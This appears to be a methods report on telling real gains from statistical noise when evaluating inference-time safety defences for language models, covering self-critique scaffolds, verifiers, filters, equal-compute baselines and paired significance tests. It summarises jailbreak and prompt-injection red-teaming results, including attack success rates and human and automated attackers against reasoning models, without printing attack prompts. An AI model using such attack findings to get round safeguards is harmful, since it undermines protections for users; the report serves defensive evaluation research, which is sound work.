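# Telling real gains from noise when testing inference-time safety methods for language models

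## What these safety methods do and what a reported gain is made of

Inference-time safety methods are meant to reduce unsafe outputs by changing how a trained language model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the refusals. Retraining is slow and expensive, and an inference-time method is quicker to add. It may be as simple as an extra sentence in the prompt or as elaborate as a second model that checks every answer.

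A paper on such a method usually reports its gain as two percentages: the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer without the method, and the share with it. It is harder to tell how much of the fall comes from the method, because language models answer partly at random and the test sets are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say the sets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and argue that noise from small test sets and other sources can make it impossible to compare defences fairly. Researchers in natural language processing and in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have argued over the same problem for years, and many of the statistical remedies come from those fields.

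### Five kinds of method

In self-correction, the model reviews and rewrites its own answer. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, splits the process into an initial response, feedback on it and a refined response. For example, if a user asks for a guide to shoplifting and the model drafts one, a second call asks the model to look for harm in the draft. A third asks it to rewrite the draft using that criticism, probably into a refusal. The code and prompts that connect these calls are called a scaffold. The model often checks its draft against written rules, as in the self-critique baseline in *RedDebate* (2025), which follows the design of Anthropic's Constitutional AI method.

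The check can also come partway through an answer. The method in *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) interrupts the model every 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compares the probabilities the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as descriptions of the text so far. If "harmful" is more probable, the program goes back to the last safe point and generates again. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 77.5% to 5.9%. Extra rounds of checking improved safety further but used more computation.

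A verifier is a model or program that accepts, rejects or ranks candidate answers before the user gets one. The common scheme is best-of-N, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes as sampling several complete answers and returning the one with the best score. For the shoplifting request, the system might sample eight answers, six of them refusals, and return the highest-scoring refusal. Best-of-N doesn't rewrite answers, so it can help only when at least one sampled answer is safe.

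Safety reminders only require adding text to the prompt. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) wrapped each user's request in text beginning "You should be a responsible ChatGPT" and repeated the message at the end. On 580 jailbreak prompts, the success rate against ChatGPT fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. Vicuna, an open model whose training had not emphasized responsible behavior, improved much less, from 86.69% to 69.62%, presumably because a reminder depends on values the model has already learned. Newer models leave less room for improvement. When Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried the reminder on Qwen3.5-4B with 200 plainly harmful prompts, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks, the unsafe rate fell from 3.67% to 1.01%, a difference of about five answers.

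An output filter reads the finished or half-finished answer and blocks it if it looks harmful, so a user who asks for a shoplifting guide gets a stock refusal instead. Some filters also read the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first filters of this kind cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

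Steering methods intervene while the model generates its answer. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) filter candidate tokens by a safety score to steer the model away from, for example, writing a shoplifting guide. A single threshold sets how strict the filter is, and a stricter filter also interferes more often with answers that were already safe. Other steering methods shift the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, towards a pattern associated with refusal.

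### What a test counts

The unsafe rate is the fraction of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. When the prompts are attacks, this is called the attack success rate. The over-refusal rate is the fraction of harmless prompts that the system refuses. A test needs both rates, because a system that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero.

Human labels are expensive, so most tests use a judge to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The judge is a model or program that is not part of the system under test. The results depend on the rule it follows. For example, Mia and colleagues' judge counts an answer as unsafe if it gives meaningful help with the harmful request, and it counts even a partial refusal of a harmless prompt as over-refusal.

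Temperature and seed control the randomness in a model's answers. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so changing it usually changes the answer at any temperature above 0. A run is one complete pass over the benchmark with one seed.

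Beyer and colleagues object that most robustness tests use temperature 0, which real chatbots rarely use, and that a model that looks safe at that setting may still produce harmful text under ordinary sampling. Some noise also remains at temperature 0. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with five seeds at each temperature. Even at temperature 0, 5 to 12% of harmful prompts changed label between seeds, partly because of hardware rounding and partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, 13 to 24% changed label.

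### An invented test

Suppose a developer wraps a model in a critic-and-revise scaffold that makes three calls per prompt, to answer, criticise and revise. The developer runs the model with and without the scaffold on the same 100 harmful prompts, and the number of unsafe answers falls from 20 without it to 12 with it. This net gain of 8 is the difference between the 11 prompts whose answers went from unsafe to safe and the 3 whose answers went from safe to unsafe. Of the rest, 9 stayed unsafe and 77 stayed safe.

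This kind of damage is common in self-correction. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on question-answering and reasoning tasks. On one set of school mathematics problems, a second pass raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 points but also made 19.1% of its initially correct answers wrong.

Suppose that rerunning the undefended model many times showed that eight of the 100 prompts always get an unsafe answer, 24 get one in half of the runs, and 68 never do. An average run would then have 8 + 12 = 20 unsafe answers, which is what the developer saw. Two runs of the undefended model would differ on about 12 prompts, roughly six in each direction, compared with 14 when the developer added the scaffold.

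These proportions are plausible. Across all of Larsen's seeds and temperatures, 18 to 28% of 876 harmful prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. But an even split is harsher than most real cases. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts changed label at least once, but more than half of those had the same label for at least 16 of 20 answers.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

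The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate in an unlimited test of the same kind. For a simple average, it is the standard deviation of the results (their typical spread) divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 20 unsafe answers in 100, it is 4 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

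A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so the interval for the undefended model's unsafe rate is about 12 to 28%. If many developers ran such tests and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Beyer and colleagues give a similar example in which 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts produce an interval of 41.7 to 58.3%. They expect the real uncertainty to be larger.

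The confidence interval for one system is a poor guide to the difference between two, because both answered the same prompts. A paired comparison, which checks how the result changed on each prompt, is usually more precise. Even so, in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a study of self-correction on ordinary tasks, the standard errors with 150 paired questions still ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points.

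The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the method makes no difference. In the invented test, 14 prompts changed, 11 in one direction and 3 in the other. If the scaffold did nothing, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 14 times splits 11 to 3 or more unevenly about 6% of the time, so p is about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the scaffold has no effect, the 6% is not the probability that the scaffold is useless.

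Power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a stated size. When power is low, a negative result is almost no evidence that the effect is absent. Positive results are also unreliable, because small effects reach significance only when chance makes them look larger than they are. *The Little Scientist* (2026), which tests parts of a scaffold for a research agent, reports that ten runs per version gave it only 26 to 40% power to detect the differences it saw between components, and that adequate power would have required 27 to 45 runs.

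### What can go into the 8 points

At least seven things can contribute to the developer's gain, and a single pair of percentages mixes them.

| Part | How it could arise in the invented test | What more data does |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | The critic finds harm in the draft and the revision removes it | Measures it more exactly |
| Prompt variance | These 100 prompts happen to suit the scaffold | More prompts shrink it; more runs on the same prompts do not |
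| Generation variance | One system had a lucky or unlucky run | More runs shrink it, and so do more prompts |
| Extra computation | Three calls give the model more chances to reach a safe answer | Leaves it in place |
| Selection by tuning | The developer tried five critic instructions on these prompts and kept the best | More runs on the same prompts can leave it in place; fresh prompts remove it |
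| Scoring error | The judge passes unsafe answers because the revision made them sound careful | Random slips average out; a consistent leaning stays |
| More refusing | The scaffold makes the model refuse more of everything | Leaves it in place |

Prompt variance and generation variance are random error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance and shows that they add up to the total variance. They are as likely to hide a gain as to create a false one, and a large enough test can make both as small as needed.

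The other sources of error are biases, which push the result in the same direction even in a bigger test. More data can then make the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this in simulation. As test items are added, the usual 95% interval contains the true value less and less often, because error from the choice of judge and prompt wording does not shrink with the number of items. In a sample of 141 safety items, the choice of judge alone accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score. A developer who uses one judge throughout can't observe that variance, and it remains in the result as bias.

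Two items on the list, extra computation and more refusing, can actually lower the unsafe rate, so whether they count as error depends on what the developer claims. In the invented test, drawing three independent answers per prompt and choosing among them with a verifier that never erred would leave 11 unsafe answers on average, one fewer than the scaffold, without any critic. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, two well-known self-correction methods performed worse than repeated sampling with the same amount of computation. Mia and colleagues tested a filter called Prompt Guard that let through no unsafe answers but also rejected every harmless prompt.

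### Three claims in one sentence

"Self-critique cuts unsafe answers by 40%" is a fair summary of a fall from 20 to 12, and it can carry three separate claims.

The most modest claim is that the system is safer, meaning that on these prompts the model gives fewer unsafe answers with its scaffold than without it. A company deciding whether to switch the scaffold on may need to know little more, provided that it also checks the cost and the over-refusal rate. Lucky runs or a lenient judge could make the claim false, but it can still be true if the gain comes only from extra computation.

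To claim that the method's own idea caused the gain, the developer also has to show that the gain came from the safety critique and not from the two additional calls. One way is a neutral-review control, which keeps all three calls but has the reviewer look for something else, such as unclear writing. If that version also ends at 12 unsafe answers, the safety instruction added nothing. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction papers often fail to separate these questions. A comparison with the model's first answers can show that revision helps, but only a comparison with strong alternatives can show that self-correction is the better method. Some papers ran one kind of experiment for one task and the other kind for the next.

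The last claim is that the gain will hold on new prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. In the invented test, the undefended model's unsafe rate is uncertain by about 2.4 points for these 100 prompts alone, and by 4 points for the wider population of similar prompts.

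A confidence interval applies only to attacks like the ones used to compute it. Mia and colleagues tested a defence that puts examples of refusals into the prompt against nine kinds of attack, using 50 harmful instructions. Three of the attacks never succeeded, but a fourth, AutoDAN, succeeded 66% of the time. No confidence interval computed from the first three would have predicted that.

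## Give the baseline the same computation

The scaffold's two extra calls alone may explain the fall from 20 unsafe answers to 12. To test this, the developer needs an equal-compute baseline, which is a simple method that uses the same model and as much computation per prompt as the scaffold.

Most of the evidence on such baselines comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Iliya Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (July 2026) tests a debate method in which three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, read one another's solutions and answer again. Debate solved 64.0% of a set of competition problems using 4,814 tokens per question, while a single sampled answer solved 55.7% using 550. Using the same 4,814 tokens to generate independent answers and return the most common one would have solved about 66.4%.

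### How to match the cost

For questions with one right answer, the usual baseline is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. This method samples several solutions independently and returns the most common final answer. The first five or ten samples usually bring most of the gain in accuracy.

The tester first counts every token the method generates, including critiques and checks the user never sees. Counting calls is easier but less fair, since a one-word verdict and a full solution each count as one call.

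The tester then needs the baseline's score at that token count. Mirzaei generated 16 solutions per question and drew random subsets of different sizes from them, 200 for each size. Each subset gave a majority answer and a token total, and the averages for each size form a curve of accuracy against tokens. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on school mathematics problems rises from 70.1% at 297 tokens to 80.9% at 4,749. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its solution three times, generated 1,784 tokens and scored 72.0%. Plain sampling scores 78.3% at that point on the curve, so Self-Refine was 6.3 points worse.

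Counting only generated tokens ignores the tokens the model has to read. A scaffold sends drafts and critiques back to the model, whereas repeated sampling sends only the question. Mirzaei checked whether this matters for best-of-eight, in which the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks one. Best-of-eight used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for the baseline. Counting input tokens made best-of-eight look worse for models below 7 billion parameters. In the worst case, its deficit grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Comparing methods by waiting time also favours the baseline if the hardware can run samples in parallel, because a critic can't start until the draft is finished.

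### Earlier warnings

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) identifies a problem separate from unequal computation. Some self-correction experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a draft that was already right could never get worse. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to choose whether to keep its answer without the correct answer, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds. On commonsense questions, it fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

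A safety scaffold has the same flaw if it keeps revising an answer until the judge that scores the test labels it safe, because the measured unsafe rate is then almost certain to fall.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), Junlin Wang and colleagues compared seven reasoning strategies under a shared cap of 20 queries or 10,000 input and output tokens. They found that self-consistency often beat more elaborate methods. They also concluded that the models of the time mostly could not evaluate their own answers. But they used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so differences of less than about ten points could have been noise.

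Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field up to May 2024. They found no convincing case of a model improving its best first answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Correction also worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, for example from running its code, or when developers had trained it on large amounts of feedback.

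One of their criticisms is that studies in which a model removes harmful content from its own answers often didn't ask for a harmless answer in the first prompt. Only the revision step included a safety instruction, so the comparison mixed the effect of revising with the effect of being told to be safe. The developer in the invented test should therefore add a short safety instruction to the baseline's prompt. If that instruction alone cut the unsafe answers from 20 to 15, the critic could account for a further reduction of only three.

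### Mirzaei's comparison

Mirzaei tested Wang's conclusion with proper statistics, comparing seven methods with repeated sampling that used the same amount of computation. The methods were a single step-by-step solution, a solution with a plan first, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion, best-of-eight and debate. All seven ran on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and four also ran on the 7-billion version. Each model answered the same 150 school problems and 150 competition problems, which gives 36 paired comparisons.

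None of the 36 combinations of method and setting was significantly better than repeated sampling, and ten were significantly worse. In all ten, the model inspected its own output. These counts use Holm's correction for the several methods tested in each setting, and a stricter correction across all 36 leaves only two significantly worse. Self-Refine, best-of-eight and a forced version of Reflexion scored below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons, but this evidence is weakened because the comparisons share questions and Mirzaei formed the group after seeing results. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points, so the methods in the other 26 comparisons may have small benefits that it missed.

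Best-of-eight gives the cleanest evidence. Mirzaei compared the solution that the model picked from eight with the most common answer among the same eight. Both methods used the same solutions, and therefore the same tokens to generate them, so only the way the final answer was chosen can explain the difference.

| Model | Problems | Model picks | Most common answer | Difference in points (95% interval) |
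|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | School | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B | Competition | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3B | School | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3B | Competition | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
| 7B | School | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B | Competition | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

The gap nearly closes at 7 billion parameters, but mainly because the larger model departs from the most common answer less often. On the competition problems, the 1.5B model did so on 55 questions and the 7B model on 24. When either the 7B model's pick or the most common answer was right, but not both, the model's pick was right only a third of the time. These counts are small, and a much larger model may well judge better.

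In Reflexion, the model evaluates its own answer and retries only if it rates the answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B rated its answers right on all 300 questions, so it never retried. It scored 74.0% on the school problems using only 323 tokens, which made Reflexion appear to be one of the best methods in the test. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry three times, it scored 71.3%, 5.0 points below the baseline at the higher token count.

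In a safety test, the critic may find nothing wrong with any draft. The scaffold then returns the original model's drafts unchanged, and any fall in the unsafe rate is due to chance. The developer should count how often the critic asks for a change.

There are several reasons not to carry these results over to safety too quickly:

- All the questions are mathematics. A critique of a maths solution can only make it right or wrong, whereas the inventors of Self-Refine designed it largely for open-ended writing, which can improve in many small ways.
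- The models are tiny by the standards of late 2026.
- Mirzaei ran each method once, so the confidence intervals cover the choice of questions but leave out generation variance in the methods that sample.
- A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut some long solutions short. On the 109 competition problems that every method finished with the 7B model, best-of-eight went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 points above it, a significant gain. Those problems are easier than the full set, so it isn't clear which analysis to trust.

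### When correction beats sampling

Repeated sampling can do worse than another method with the same sampling budget. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its own mathematics solutions. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, sampling all 32 independently and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by 7.4%, while sampling 16 and having the model correct each one raised it by 10.5%. But the training changed the model's weights, so this isn't an inference-time method in the sense used here. Before the training, asking the model to correct its first answer lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

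*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) trains two very small networks without changing the main model. One spots solutions that are probably wrong, and the other chooses where to cut them off. The program keeps the part before the cut, adds "Resolve this concisely" as a new user message and lets the model continue. The paper compares 16 solutions plus up to 16 corrections with 32 full solutions, on four models and six mathematics benchmarks.

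Jeon and colleagues report a rise in average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. This average covers all the solutions to a question, so the baseline doesn't benefit from drawing more of them. A fairer measure is the accuracy of the single solution that the first network rates highest. The gain is still large by that measure, from 52.0% for plain sampling to 63.0% with corrections. Some of it may come from a tight length limit, since the correction tells the model to be concise and long solutions often hit the limit. When they doubled the limit, their method's lead in average accuracy over the best rival method shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9.

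The evidence from Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, is harder to interpret. Their method, Self-Thought, has the model write an abstract description of the task and use it to solve the problem again. It matched or beat self-consistency when both had three or five tries. But each round of Self-Thought takes two calls, so five rounds can need 11 calls including the first attempt, against five for self-consistency. Matching the methods by tokens instead of tries might have changed the result.

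### What replaces the vote in a safety test

*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) notes that self-consistency is hard to apply to open-ended tasks because they lack a clear voting mechanism. Harmful requests have this problem because they have no single correct answer for a program to count.

The developer could sort the answers into refusals and unsafe answers and go with the majority, but this helps little on prompts where the model is about equally likely to give either. If each sample is unsafe with probability p, at least two of three are unsafe with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is one half when p is one half. In the invented test, majority voting would still give unsafe answers to the eight prompts that always get one and to half of the 24 that sometimes do, so the total would stay at 20.

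A better rule is to refuse if any of the three samples is a refusal. A wavering prompt then gets an unsafe answer only if all three samples are unsafe, which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The expected number of unsafe answers is 8 + 24 × 0.125 = 11, compared with 12 for the scaffold. A perfect verifier choosing among the three samples would not lower this number. The rule needs only a program that recognises refusals, but it will also refuse more harmless requests.

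A difference of one answer doesn't show that sampling is better than the scaffold, especially since 11 is an average over many runs and 12 comes from a single run. But the developer can't attribute the 8-point gain to the critic, because three chances to refuse would have been enough to produce it.

The same calculation gives the whole baseline curve. The expected unsafe rate with k samples is the average of pᵏ over the prompts, so one, two, three and four samples give 20, 14, 11 and 9.5 unsafe answers. The curve never goes below 8, the number of prompts that the model always answers unsafely. If the scaffold fixes many of those eight prompts, extra sampling can't explain those fixes.

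In a real test the developer doesn't know p, but one pool of samples is enough to estimate the curve. Suppose that 8 of 16 samples for a prompt are unsafe. The probability that three samples drawn from the pool are all unsafe is (8 × 7 × 6) / (16 × 15 × 14), or 0.1. This estimate is below 0.125 because this pool happened to split evenly. Other pools for the same prompt would split differently, and the average estimate over all possible pools is exactly 0.125.

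Input tokens can also matter. Suppose the request is 100 tokens long and every call generates 300. The scaffold and the three samples then both generate 900 tokens. The critic's input includes the request and the draft, and the last call's input also includes the critique, so the scaffold uses 1,200 input tokens in total, while the three samples use 300. If input tokens cost as much as output tokens, the scaffold's budget would pay for five samples, which would leave 8.75 unsafe answers. Input tokens usually cost less, so the fair figure is between 8.75 and 11.

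The refusal rule can use even less computation if the program draws one sample at a time and stops at the first refusal. The 68 prompts that the model always refuses need one sample each, those it sometimes refuses need 1.75 on average, and those it never refuses need three. That makes 134 samples for 100 harmful prompts, compared with the scaffold's 300 calls. But the model rarely refuses harmless prompts, so the program would nearly always draw all three samples for them. The developer should measure the computation used on both kinds of prompt.

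### Why a verifier limits resampling

Another simple baseline draws samples until a verifier accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that the verifier's false acceptances limit this baseline's accuracy, because resampling only replaces answers that the verifier rejects. Even with unlimited attempts on a task, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct.

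In a safety test, extra attempts can even increase the number of unsafe answers. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of unsafe answers and always accepts safe ones, and the system refuses if the verifier accepts none of the attempts. With one attempt, the invented test would have 8 × 0.1 + 24 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 unsafe answers on average. With three attempts it would have about 4, and with unlimited attempts about 10, because the verifier would eventually accept an unsafe answer to every stubborn prompt. Real verifiers repeat the same mistake on similar answers, so the number would probably rise more slowly, but it would still rise. Extra attempts mainly help with harmless prompts whose first answer the verifier wrongly rejects.

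Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect in programming. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to find which accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones, so some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties it was zero, meaning it was best to return nothing. A developer who considers one harmful answer worse than several unnecessary refusals should also expect the best number of attempts to be low.

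### More reasoning as a baseline

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the developer could also use the scaffold's tokens for longer reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). On tasks with clear rules, such as ignoring an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page, more reasoning often lowered the attack success rate towards zero.

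On 60 harmful requests combined with 35 known jailbreaks, safety scores rose with the amount of reasoning. But an automated attacker that kept rewording its requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request and the judge then marked answers as failures even though they may not have broken the model's rules.

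They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how much it was reasoning. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. Each average comes from only 20 successful attacks.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, the share of hidden instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

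If longer reasoning barely changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, it is an easy baseline to beat. A developer who compares the scaffold only with longer reasoning could still be reporting the effect of three chances to refuse. Repeated sampling is a harder baseline, and the report should include that comparison too. The developer also has to repeat the comparison for each model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested models that read images and found that extra computation helped mostly when earlier training had already made the model resistant to attacks.

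When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning itself instead of the final answer, longer reasoning made the models less safe, lowering their scores on harmful requests by 20 to 40%. More text gives a model more opportunities to write something harmful. The same applies to a scaffold's drafts and critiques, so the judge should score any that the user can see.

### The neutral-review control

Repeated sampling shows whether the scaffold is worth the extra computation, but not which part of it works. To find that out, the developer needs the neutral-review control, in which the reviewer looks for unclear writing instead of harm. A model with safety training may notice on rereading an answer that it shouldn't have given it, even if the review was for something else. If the neutral version ended at 15 unsafe answers, five points of the eight-point improvement would come from having any review and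 three from the safety instruction.

Wan and colleagues ran a control of this kind for Self-Thought. They replaced the abstract description of the task with an ordinary summary and kept a similar number of steps. The summary version did clearly worse on two sets of competition problems, which suggests the extra steps alone don't explain the gain. This control is better evidence for their idea than the comparison with self-consistency, although each set had only 30 problems.

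The control has to be similar in length as well as in the number of calls. If neutral reviews are two sentences long and safety reviews fill a page, the developer is again comparing different amounts of computation. The neutral instruction can also make answers less safe, because making a guide to shoplifting clearer makes it more useful. If the neutral version ended at 24 unsafe answers, the safety instruction would seem to be worth 12 points, although the scaffold is only 8 points better than a single answer. The developer should therefore report the single-answer result next to both versions.

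The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. If the neutral version ended at 19, the safety instruction would clearly matter, but three samples and a refusal rule would still do as well as the scaffold.

### If only the whole system matters

A company that wants fewer harmful answers has other options besides the scaffold, even if it may not care whether the improvement comes from the critique or the extra calls. It could use the same three calls to draw three samples and apply a refusal rule, which leaves 11 unsafe answers in the invented test and can respond faster. The company might still prefer the scaffold, for instance because the refusal rule turns away too many harmless requests, but it can only make that choice if someone has tested both.

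The cause of the gain also matters when the company changes its system. If the gain comes from repeated chances to refuse, it will disappear with a new model that gives the same answer to a harmful prompt every time. The company would then be paying for three calls that are no safer than one.

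## Choose the test and the number of prompts

Even with a fair baseline, an apparent gain can be due to luck. With a different 100 prompts, unsafe answers might have fallen from 20 to 17 instead of 12, or not fallen at all. A significance test checks for this kind of luck, and a sample-size calculation, done before the test, shows how many prompts the developer needs to detect a gain of a given size. The examples below mostly compare the scaffold with the undefended model, but the same methods apply to an equal-compute baseline or a neutral-review control.

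### Compare the systems prompt by prompt

Both systems answered the same 100 prompts, so the results fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Safe with scaffold | Unsafe with scaffold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without scaffold | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Unsafe without scaffold | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Many papers report only the totals, so readers must treat the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the difference in that case as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates. Here, standard errors of 4.0 and 3.2 points give 5.2 points for the difference and a 95% interval of 8 ± 10 points. The interval includes zero, so on this evidence the scaffold may have no effect.

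With the full table, the developer can score each prompt +1 if the scaffold fixed an unsafe answer, −1 if it broke a safe one and 0 if the label stayed the same. The average score is 0.08, which is the 8-point gain. Fourteen of the 100 scores are +1 or −1, so the variance of all 100 is 0.14 − 0.08², or 0.134. The standard error is the square root of 0.134/100, about 3.7 points, and the interval now runs from 0.8 to 15.2.

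The interval is narrower because the two systems tend to fail on the same prompts. Miller shows that pairing subtracts 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B from the variance, where r is the correlation between the two systems' labels. In the invented test r is 0.51, and pairing halves the variance. Doubling the number of prompts would have the same effect, but pairing requires no extra prompts. Yeh's *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (2000) found that language-processing results were often correlated in this way, and that tests which ignored the correlation understated the significance of differences.

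### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts whose labels changed, because the 86 whose labels stayed the same give no evidence about which system is safer. The exact form of the test is the coin-toss calculation from the start of the report. Fourteen fair coins can land in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 equally likely ways, and 940 of these split 11 to 3 or more unevenly, so p is 940/16,384 = 0.057.

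The same two headline numbers can come with very different p-values, depending on how many answers the scaffold broke:

| Answers fixed | Answers broken | Unsafe answers | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 20 to 12 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 3 | 20 to 12 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 12 | 20 to 12 | 0.22 |

A paper that reports only "20% to 12%" omits the numbers needed to tell these cases apart. *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) shows the same effect in a plot of p-values against the size of the gain for many pairs of systems. Pairs built by the same research group fell on a different curve from pairs built by different groups, presumably because related systems disagree on fewer items.

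A permutation test swaps the two systems' labels at random, separately for each prompt. If the scaffold makes no difference, the swapped data are as likely as the real data. The p-value is the share of these random relabelings that produce a gap of at least 8 in either direction. When the judge marks each answer safe or unsafe, only the 14 changed prompts matter, and the calculation is identical to the exact McNemar test. The permutation test also works when the judge gives each answer a harm score between 0 and 1.

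### The paired bootstrap and other measures

Some measures aren't averages over prompts, so the simple standard-error formulas don't apply. A classic example is BLEU, a translation score that counts word sequences shared with a human translation across the whole test set. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) proposed the paired bootstrap for it. This method draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both systems on this set and repeats the process about 1,000 times. If one system wins in at least 95% of the draws, Koehn calls it significantly better.

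Koehn checked the method on 30,000 sentences, where a Spanish-to-English system scored 28.9 and a Danish-to-English system 26.9. Across 100 test sets of 300 sentences each, the bootstrap showed the Spanish system to be significantly better in 65 and missed the real difference in the other 35.

In the invented test, the scaffold has fewer unsafe answers than the undefended model in about 98% of bootstrap draws, and the middle 95% of the gains range from 1 to 15 points. The bootstrap is also useful for ratios. A fall from 20 to 12 is a 40% cut in unsafe answers, but that figure is much less precise than it sounds, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 63% by a standard approximation for paired data.

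Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, turned such advice into a procedure for choosing a test. If the developer knows the distribution of the test statistic, a test built on that distribution has the most power. Otherwise they recommend the bootstrap or a permutation test, unless the data are too large to resample. Dror and Reichart (2018) added a table that matches tests to measures. Applied to safety tests, the advice looks roughly like this:

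| What the test measures | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, one answer per prompt | Exact McNemar |
| Graded harm score, or the share of unsafe answers over several runs | Permutation test, or a paired t-test on a large set |
| Relative cut, F-score or another ratio | Paired bootstrap or permutation test |
| Any of these, with near-duplicate prompts | The same test, with each family of prompts treated as one unit |

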